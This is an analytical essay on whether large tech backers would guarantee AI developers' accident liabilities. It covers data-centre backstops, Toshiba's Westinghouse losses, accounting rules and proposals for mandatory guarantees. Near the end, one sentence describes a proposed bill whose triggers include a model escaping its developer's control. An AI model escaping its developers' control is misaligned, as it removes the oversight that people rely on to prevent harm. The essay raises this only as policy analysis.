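The September figure for data centres comes from *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026), which also reports that Alphabet has promised another $27.7 billion of backstops. The energy guarantees, which help Alphabet's partners buy electrical equipment for its data centres, now extend to January 2049, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. Some customers can also return TPU systems at a discounted price, which could cost Alphabet up to $6.6 billion. These promises total $98.5 billion. The total appears to include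 up to $10 billion of guarantees for Crux AI, a cloud company that Google set up with Blackstone and in which it holds a minority stake.

Most of these promises are untested. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Shah (2026), Google's data-centre backstops covered about ten sites in July, all unfinished, and had not yet taken effect. They show that Google will sign a guarantee, but not how readily it would pay.

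Investors in Alphabet have started to pay attention to its commitments. Its shares fell by as much as 13.7 per cent on 29 October, after it published its third-quarter results and filing. The yearly cost of insuring its debt for five years rose to 0.84 per cent of the sum insured, according to 信報財經新聞's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. The results had also disappointed the market, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the guarantees.

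A regulator would have to count these promises before accepting Google as the guarantor of a developer's accident debts. A disaster that shut down much of the AI industry could oblige Google to pay victims and landlords at the same time, and leave it with data centres that few companies wanted to rent. Squire identified this problem at AIG, though Alphabet is far richer. It had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, including $75.2 billion of SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

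Broadcom has disclosed less about whom it is supporting. It reported its $29 billion guarantee on a Form 8-K, which American companies file to announce important events. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that the form calls the supported company "a customer", while the press release names Anthropic. The omission does not harm the lenders, who know who the customer is, but accident victims could not claim under a guarantee without knowing which developer it covered.

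### Support for OpenAI

Similar public guarantees of OpenAI's rent or debts by Microsoft, Nvidia or Amazon are hard to find, though one may exist that doesn't name OpenAI, as Broadcom's filing shows. The rating agency KBRA (2026) counted about $3.2 trillion of commitments and maximum contingent support at seven companies, including these three, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. That total includes the companies' own purchase and lease obligations, so it doesn't show how much they have guaranteed for others.

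A cloud company can also support a developer without signing a guarantee. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains that suppliers and data-centre builders borrow against long leases and purchase orders from highly rated companies. If Microsoft rents a building itself and sells the computing to OpenAI, the landlord's lenders can rely on Microsoft's credit. Microsoft still owes the rent if OpenAI stops paying, so it bears much the same risk as a guarantor. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft may already expose Microsoft to this risk, depending on how much capacity Microsoft has reserved to meet that commitment.

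The most definite plan for a backstop that could help OpenAI involves Broadcom. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say Anthropic's chip financing is the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amazon supports Anthropic with a credit facility rather than a guarantee. The facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and closes 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing. When Anthropic draws on it, Amazon receives convertible notes or shares. Amazon's other promises of capital to Anthropic are not guarantees either.

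### Which terms a safety guarantee could copy

A safety guarantee could have a maximum, as the Broadcom and Google promises do. In a lease, the maximum follows from the rent, but the parties to a safety guarantee would have to choose one without knowing how large an accident might be. Companies sometimes make open-ended promises. Alphabet indemnifies advertisers, cloud customers and others against certain claims, including some over intellectual property, and only some of those agreements limit the amount. Alphabet says in its filing that it cannot reasonably estimate the most it might owe, but that its past payments have not materially affected its results. That record is probably why it accepts the uncertainty, and it has no such record for AI disasters.

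The payment schedule is harder to copy in a safety guarantee. Each month's rent reduces what Google might have to pay, but a month without an accident does not reduce what a developer might owe for a later one. The risk may even grow as more customers use a model. A guarantee could cover a single model and wind down after the developer retired it, provided that nobody else had a copy. After an accident, a guarantee could follow a payment schedule if the developer settled in instalments, as BP did.

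Collateral would make a safety guarantee more attractive to the backer but less useful to the victims. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and owes victims $100 billion. Ignoring other creditors, the victims would collect $50 billion without a guarantee. Now suppose Amazon had guaranteed $20 billion of the damages and the developer had pledged it $20 billion of assets as collateral. Amazon would pay the victims $20 billion and keep the pledged assets, and the victims would collect the remaining $30 billion from the developer. They would still receive $50 billion in total, though the guarantee might get them part of it sooner or put them ahead of other creditors for that part.

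The chip financing avoids this problem because the lenders' money buys the collateral, racks that somebody can sell or use if Anthropic defaults. Damages compensate for past injuries and losses, so paying them leaves nothing to resell. Even the racks would protect Broadcom poorly if a disaster had reduced demand for AI everywhere.

For the same reason, the right to take over a lease has no good equivalent when the guarantee covers damages. If Fluidstack fails, Google gets a working data centre for its rent. A guarantor that paid a developer's victims might be able to take over the model, but after a disaster the model could be worth very little or be too dangerous to run. Google would also face objections from competition regulators if it acquired Anthropic's models this way. A right to take over would make more sense when the guarantee covers a duty to act. If Anthropic failed to arrange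 a required test, the contract could allow the guarantor to hire an independent laboratory and charge Anthropic for the work. Anthropic would have to grant access to the model for this purpose when it signed the contract.

A developer could pay for a safety guarantee in shares, much as the data-centre owners gave Google rights to buy their shares. The $4 billion yearly fee in the earlier example equals 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's value when it listed. If both figures use the same share count, Google could accept that fee in shares for about six years before its stake rose from 13.7 per cent to its cap of 14.99 per cent. Amazon may already have reached its own cap.

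Shares are a worse way to pay a backer for covering accidents than for covering rent. A data-centre owner's shares may remain valuable after one tenant defaults, particularly if Google takes over the lease. But a disaster large enough to trigger a safety guarantee could make the developer's shares nearly worthless just when the backer had to pay the victims. The backer could sell the shares as it received them, but it would then have less reason to care about the developer's future.

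Google and Broadcom gain sales from their promises. Broadcom has told investors that Anthropic is on course to become its largest customer for custom AI chips in 2027. According to Shah, Google's executives expect TPU revenue to exceed the obligations under the data-centre guarantees. Without these promises, lenders might have financed fewer chips or data centres, and both companies could have lost business. A promise to pay accident victims does not normally bring in customers, but it could if large buyers insisted on it, as some businesses wanted protection against copyright claims before they would use AI tools.

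The Texas lenders obtained Google's guarantee because they could withhold the loan, and Google promised no more than they required. People who might be injured by a future model have no such leverage, but a regulator could bargain for them if it could block the model's release, as the American oil regulator can block the transfer of a lease. Google and Amazon would then have their own sales to protect, because Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with each and will struggle to pay for that computing if it can't release its models.

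## Why a backer would refuse to guarantee safety obligations

Nobody appears to have publicly asked a backer to guarantee a developer's safety obligations, and no backer is known to have refused. Any explanation of why one would refuse is therefore inferred from what backers have done in similar deals and what has happened to guarantors in other industries.

The public argument has been about the developers. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI laboratories a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The article's headline mentions hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, but the quoted remarks concern "these labs". At the time, senators were discussing whether developers should have to prove that they take reasonable precautions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*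 (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan, mentions no duty for the companies that fund the developers.

### A loss without a limit

A backer that gives no guarantee can lose only its stake. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $290 billion at the listing. Losing all of it would still leave Amazon with a business worth about $2.5 trillion. If Amazon guaranteed all of Anthropic's debts from accidents, a large enough disaster could wipe out the rest of Amazon's value too. Amazon's board can avoid that risk at no cost by declining to sign.

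Backers already try to limit what they can lose on a developer. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, draws on internal documents the agency obtained from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic using its legal powers. According to the report, one of the cloud companies had noted that if its developer defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity it had built or use it itself. An accident guarantee would give the backer no such asset to resell.

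A guarantee can hurt a parent badly, as it did the Japanese company Toshiba. Toshiba bought Westinghouse, an American reactor builder, in 2006. In 2008 American utilities ordered four reactors from Westinghouse, two for the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two for V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and Toshiba guaranteed Westinghouse's obligations to the owners of both plants. The work fell years behind schedule and ran billions of dollars over budget. In 2015 Westinghouse bought the construction firm Stone & Webster and took full responsibility for all the projects, according to World Nuclear News' *Toshiba warns of ¥1 trillion loss for FY2016*. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

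The guarantees let the plants' owners claim from Toshiba, which would otherwise have lost only its investment in Westinghouse and any money it had lent. In June 2017 Toshiba agreed to pay Vogtle's owners $3.68 billion in instalments ending in January 2021. The owners could not ask for more "even in the event of future increases in construction costs", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Vogtle agreement caps Toshiba obligation*. In July Toshiba agreed to pay up to $2.168 billion for V.C. Summer, whose owners then abandoned the reactors. It finished paying for Vogtle in December 2017, three years early, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle owners receive full payment from Toshiba*. Paying gave Toshiba the right to claim the money back from Westinghouse, but Westinghouse was bankrupt, and Toshiba planned to sell the claim.

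When Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy, its parent, Toshiba, forecast a loss of about ¥1 trillion for the year and said there was substantial doubt that it could stay in business. In April 2017 Toshiba reported that its debts exceeded its assets by ¥225.6 billion, although its auditor would not approve the figures, according to Accounting Today. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that rating agencies had downgraded Toshiba, that it had broken the terms of some of its loans, and that it had warned it might fail the financial test for renewing a construction licence it relied on. To raise money, Toshiba put its prized memory-chip business up for sale, according to Fortune (2017), and sold it the following year.

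The guarantees caused only part of Toshiba's financial trouble. The company blamed the Stone & Webster purchase for a write-off of several billion dollars, and it had also lent money to Westinghouse. It set aside ¥980 billion (about $8.9 billion) for the guarantees and bad loans together. The two guarantee settlements came to about $5.8 billion, roughly two-thirds of that sum.

Toshiba had far more power over Westinghouse than Amazon or Google has over Anthropic, and it still could not prevent the loss. A cautious director at Amazon could reasonably take this as a warning. The owners of the Vogtle plant would see the case differently, because they received everything the settlement promised them even though their contractor had gone bankrupt.

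Capping the guarantee would answer most of this objection. The contract could fix the backer's maximum payment at the start and rule out any later increase, as the Vogtle settlement did. The burden would also be smaller for a larger backer: the sum that so badly damaged Toshiba equals about two weeks of Microsoft's recent profit. Toshiba's experience is a good reason to refuse a guarantee that is unlimited or large relative to the backer's wealth, but not to refuse one for a few billion dollars. If a disaster's damages exceeded the cap, the victims would bear the excess.

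### Inspection, vetoes and competition law

A backer could also refuse because it would be liable for risks it could not see or prevent. To protect itself, it would want the right to inspect the developer's safety work and block a dangerous release. Developers have reason to withhold both rights, and competition authorities might treat a veto over releases as a form of control.

According to the FTC, the backers already receive a good deal of information. Some partnerships give them access to a developer's models, training methods, revenue figures and customer counts. At least one lets the companies place engineers in each other's teams, at least one gives the backer's executives a formal opportunity to advise the developer, and at least one entitles the backer to advance notice of important decisions. Most of these rights serve commercial purposes, and a backer could exercise them without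 learning whether a model is dangerous.

Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. Regulators would probably take more interest in a right to block OpenAI's releases. The FTC's staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and two commissioners partly dissented from publishing the staff's report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

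Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal as a merger if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which requires much less than a majority of the shares. The authority may examine any holding of 15 per cent or more, and sometimes smaller ones. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped by contract at 14.99 per cent, just below that threshold, whether or not the threshold is the reason for the cap.

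In September 2024 the authority dropped its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small to give it jurisdiction. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it closed a review of Microsoft and OpenAI that it had opened in late 2023, finding that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control. The authority did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, as a merger, but cleared it.

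These decisions suggest that a veto over releases could make an investment reviewable as a merger, particularly now that Anthropic is too large to avoid review on grounds of size. The Inflection decision also shows that a review can end without a prohibition. A backer mostly risks delay, legal costs and scrutiny of the rest of its business.

The backer could avoid most of this risk by giving up the veto and leaving inspection to an independent body. Google could, for example, guarantee damages from Anthropic's current models and agree to cover each new one only after an inspector had certified it. Anthropic could still release an uncertified model, but without Google's cover. Google would decide what to cover, as an insurer does, and Anthropic would keep control of its products. Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and its prospectus repeats the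 commitment, according to thezvi. People harmed by an uncertified model could not claim on the guarantee, so the arrangement would fully protect the public only if a regulator prohibited uncovered releases.

### Accounts, credit ratings and directors

American accounting rules may require a company to report the cost of a guarantee long before anyone claims on it. The standard, ASC 460, divides a guarantee into a duty to stand ready to pay while the promise lasts and a duty to pay if the other company defaults. The guarantor must record a liability at the start equal to the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an unrelated company would charge for giving it. Deloitte's *Roadmap* explains that this requirement applies even when a default is unlikely, because the liability includes the duty to stand ready.

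The standard gives little guidance on how to account for this liability later. According to Deloitte's *4.12 Guarantees*, an official at the US securities regulator said in 2003 that companies would usually reduce the liability gradually over the life of the guarantee. If a claim becomes probable, the guarantor must record the expected loss under a separate rule, and its profits may fall suddenly.

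Amazon would have trouble putting an initial value on a guarantee of damages Anthropic owes, because the risk of an AI disaster has no market price. If the guarantee had no cap, Amazon would also have to tell investors that it could not state the most it might have to pay.

Alphabet may find it easier to guarantee its own subsidiaries. According to Grant Thornton, ASC 460 has an exception for parent guarantees that is missing from the international rules. Alphabet's group accounts also already include its subsidiaries' debts, so a parent guarantee would change those accounts much less than Amazon's accounts would change if it guaranteed a company it does not control.

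Credit-rating agencies may treat a large guarantee much like debt. If an open-ended guarantee raised the interest rate on $100 billion of a backer's borrowing by a tenth of a percentage point, the backer would pay an extra $100 million a year, even if no accident ever happened.

Directors' duties are less of an obstacle to a guarantee than they may seem. The directors of a Delaware company such as Amazon must inform themselves properly and act in the company's interest, but courts rarely overrule business decisions that directors make in good faith. A shareholder would have a better case if the directors promised tens of billions of dollars for nothing, because Delaware law does not let directors give away the company's assets. A board that obtained a fee, a cap on the guarantee and an independent estimate of the risk should be safe from such a claim.

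These costs depend heavily on the size of the guarantee. Alphabet recorded $815 million for data-centre backstops, less than 2 per cent of the maximum $43.8 billion they could have cost it. A capped safety guarantee of a few billion dollars might require a larger percentage because the risk is harder to estimate, but the amount would still be very small for a company of Alphabet's size.

### Helping rivals and other shareholders

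A guarantee might also strengthen a backer's competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell their own AI models, and a hospital worried about accidents might choose Anthropic's model over Google's because Google had guaranteed payment of any damages. According to the FTC, one cloud company described its partnership with a developer as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. That company would have little reason to keep guaranteeing the developer's obligations once its own model was competitive.

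But the backers also profit when the competitor succeeds. Cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Google has already guaranteed some of Anthropic's leases despite competing with it. Rivalry may therefore affect the price and length of a guarantee more than whether a backer gives one.

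A harder problem is that the backer would have to share the benefits of a guarantee, such as new customers, with the developer's other shareholders. Suppose Amazon guaranteed Anthropic's damages at an expected cost of $100 million a year. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, so the guarantee would have to be worth about $680 million a year to Anthropic before Amazon's share of the benefit covered its cost. Google and the public shareholders would receive the rest of the benefit without taking on any of the risk.

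A fee would solve this. If Anthropic paid Amazon the $100 million, Amazon would bear only $14.7 million of it through its shares, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. Several backers could also divide the guarantee in proportion to their stakes. Neither problem arises at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of it.

### A richer defendant

A backer may fear that its guarantee would attract lawsuits. Suppose a start-up has $200 million, and people injured by its model have a 10 per cent chance of winning $5 billion in a case that would cost $60 million to bring. Without a guarantee, they could collect at most the start-up's $200 million, so their expected recovery would be $20 million and no sensible lawyer would take the case. With a guarantee of the full amount, their expected recovery would be $500 million, and the guarantor would probably be asked to fund a generous settlement.

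This argument assumes that the lawsuit is a bad thing. If the start-up was careless, the guarantee lets its victims bring a claim they would not have brought against a company too poor to pay, which is much of the reason for having a guarantee. The backer has a fair complaint if the start-up was careful and the 10 per cent is the chance of a mistaken verdict. Courts will see both kinds of case, and nobody knows in what proportion.

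The backer can reduce the number of weak claims while remaining liable for strong ones. It could reserve the right to take part in the developer's defence and pay only after a final judgment or an approved settlement, though this would also delay payment of strong claims. The contract could also state that the backer takes on no duty to supervise the developer, because claimants might otherwise treat the guarantee as evidence that the backer helped run the business.

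A rich backer can be sued even if it refuses to give a guarantee. Claimants have already sued Google and Microsoft over chatbots made by other companies, although without a guarantee they have to prove that the backer itself did something wrong. The fear that a guarantee will attract lawsuits is also weaker for a developer such as Anthropic, which already has enough money to be worth suing.

### The developer's own reasons to decline

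A developer might turn down a guarantee even if a backer offered one. Anthropic gives its strategic investors no votes, but a guarantee with safety conditions could give them some influence. For example, Amazon might threaten to end its guarantee shortly before an important release unless Anthropic agreed to buy more computing power. The FTC's staff found that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers may already make it harder for developers to change providers, and a guarantee that no other company would replace could make it harder still.

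A developer would also be reluctant to let a competitor inspect its work, and would have to pay for cover that mostly benefits strangers. If its rivals did not buy the same cover, it would have higher costs and might release more slowly, and would gain only a reputation for prudence.

A developer may still have few alternatives to a backer's guarantee. Anthropic told investors that it might not obtain insurance for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted by National Law Review. If a large customer insisted on outside cover, a developer might want a backer's guarantee, provided that no single backer could withdraw it at short notice. A fixed term, an independent inspector and several guarantors would protect both the developer's independence and the backers' money.

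### What a refusal would show

A backer might refuse to guarantee a developer's damages because it thinks an accident is likely, but it would also refuse if it could not measure the risk, had no power to reduce it or saw no reason to give up limited liability for free. So even if Microsoft knows OpenAI's technology well, a refusal to guarantee OpenAI's damages would not by itself show that Microsoft thinks an accident is likely.

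Imagine 100 backers, 20 of whom privately believe that their developer is dangerous. Of those 20, 19 refuse to give a guarantee. Of the other 80, 64 also refuse, for ordinary commercial reasons. Only 19 of the 83 backers who refuse, about 23 per cent, therefore believe that their developer is dangerous, so a refusal should barely raise an outsider's estimate from the 20 per cent they would have assumed before asking.

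A backer's refusal would be much more informative if the offer were generous. Suppose someone offered a backer $100 million a year for a guarantee capped at $1 billion, with a reliable inspector and narrow conditions for payment. A backer that put the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 per cent would expect to pay out $10 million a year. A backer that refused the offer would either think the risk many times higher or fear something the fee did not cover, such as the publicity after an accident. A regulator that wants to know what backers believe should therefore ask what they would charge for a guarantee.

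A low fee for a guarantee would be evidence only about disasters that courts and claimants would survive. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was low but could be as high as 10 per cent, according to Pringle. A guarantor can ignore that risk when setting its fee, because nobody would be left to make a claim. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if everybody died.

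A backer's willingness to sign can also be misleading. Squire's work suggests that a heavily indebted company may sell guarantees cheaply because it would be insolvent in any disaster that led to a claim.

### Terms a backer might accept

Most of a backer's objections are to a guarantee that is unpaid, permanent and unlimited. A narrower guarantee could meet them, but each concession would leave someone else with part of the risk.

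| Backer's objection | Possible term | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has no limit | A cap on all claims combined | Victims bear losses above the cap |
| The promise may last for decades | Cover only for models released within five years, with a deadline for claims | Some harm may appear after the deadline |
| The backer cannot inspect or veto | An independent inspector, and a right not to cover new models | The inspector may miss a danger |
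| Other shareholders benefit for free | A fee from the developer, and shares split among backers | If one backer fails, its share may go unpaid |
| Claimants gain a richer defendant | Narrow triggers and payment only on a final judgment | Valid claims take longer to pay |

A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress offers one template for a narrow trigger. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

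A guarantee could use the same three categories, which would spare the backer from arguing over defamation, copyright and bad medical advice. The thresholds would work less well, because 49 injured people would receive nothing from the backer, however badly they were hurt and however little money the developer had left. It would be better for the backer to start paying once the developer itself had paid a fixed amount, regardless of the number of victims.

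Suppose Amazon and Google jointly guaranteed Anthropic's damages up to $10 billion, and each year there was a 1 per cent chance of a claim for the full amount. Leaving smaller claims aside, they could expect to pay $100 million a year. If they divided the guarantee in proportion to their stakes, Amazon would expect to pay about $52 million and Google about $48 million. Amazon could lose at most $5.2 billion, less than 2 per cent of the value of its stake at the listing.

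Backers would want more than $100 million a year, because they would be accepting a small chance of a very large loss. If they charged another 3 per cent of the cap each year for bearing that risk, the fee would total $400 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it is about 0.6 per cent of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

The estimate of 1 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. If the real chance were 5 per cent, the backers would expect to pay $500 million a year, which is more than they would earn from the fee. They could not work out which figure was right from any record of past disasters. The cap protects them from the worst of this uncertainty, because the most they can owe does not depend on the probability.

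But Anthropic doesn't currently need help to pay a $10 billion claim. If the backers paid only after its own money ran out, the guarantee would matter only in a much rarer disaster, so the fee should be lower. The same guarantee would be far more useful to people harmed by a start-up worth $5 billion, but a $400 million fee would take 8 per cent of the company's value every year. As Pitchford found for lenders, a heavy charge can leave the owners with less to lose and so less reason to be careful. A cap of about $1 billion would be more realistic for a start-up, with a fee of perhaps $40 million at the same rates.

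### Making a guarantee compulsory

Backers will volunteer a safety guarantee only if they expect to gain from it, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal. This is the main argument for requiring guarantees by law. An October 2026 opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, adds a fairness argument that limited liability is a privilege the state grants on the assumption that somebody will insure, regulate or otherwise compensate for the harms a company causes. If nobody does so for frontier AI, the state may attach conditions to the privilege. The article calls for developers to hold a federal licence backed by insurance and compensation funds, though it argues that no fund could compensate for an existential disaster.

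The fairness argument does not show that investors should pay. Amazon supplies money and computing, but Anthropic decides what to release. A law could account for this difference by requiring the developer to prove it has cover but letting it choose the source, such as an insurer, a bank or a backer. Norway normally asks an oil company's parent for the guarantee, which makes sense because the parent controls the company.

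Placing the duty on the developer also helps answer the objection that requiring guarantees would drive investors away. Suppose the law made every shareholder with more than 10 per cent of a developer a guarantor. Amazon and Google could sell shares until they fell below the threshold, or provide money through loans and computing contracts instead. Developers would have less capital, and victims would have no guarantor. If the duty fell on the developer, Amazon could keep its shares and decide separately whether to sell a guarantee.

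A developer might find no one willing to guarantee its obligations, and a law that forbade releases without a guarantee would then keep its model off the market. Some supporters of such a law would welcome that result. But backers may refuse only because they can't measure the risk, so the law could also block a safe model while the market for guarantees is new. A modest requirement that rose over time would give guarantors a chance to learn how to assess the risk.

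A second objection is that requiring guarantees would favour developers owned by large companies. Alphabet could quickly guarantee Google DeepMind's obligations without charging a fee, while an independent start-up would have to pay an outside guarantor. The start-up might sell itself to Alphabet or Microsoft to get the same guarantee, leaving fewer companies in control of the technology.

Part of Alphabet's advantage is deserved, because it could pay the victims. But its wealth doesn't show that its subsidiary is careful, and a parent's guarantee doesn't bring in an outsider to check. Trout wants any insurance mandate for AI to exclude pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A parent's guarantee has a similar weakness when the parent also makes the decisions that create the risk. The law could require independent inspection for every guarantor, including parents,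 and exempt developers whose models fall below a set capability level. These two rules would remove much of the unfair advantage while keeping the money a rich parent can provide.

The case for requiring a guarantee is therefore reasonably strong if the law caps the amount, places the duty on the developer and covers only the most capable models. It is much weaker if the law makes investors liable for everything a developer does.

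Congress is not close to passing either. President Trump has suggested that existing powers over technology companies are enough, and even the narrower Senate proposal on reasonable precautions faces long odds, according to Ya Libnan. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators also want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Their proposal does not mention backers, but it would still give guarantees more to cover, since a guarantor owes victims nothing until the developer does. A government agency could ask for a capped guarantee the next time it buys a developer's models, without waiting for the proposal to pass. The bids would provide the first real evidence of how backers would price the risk.
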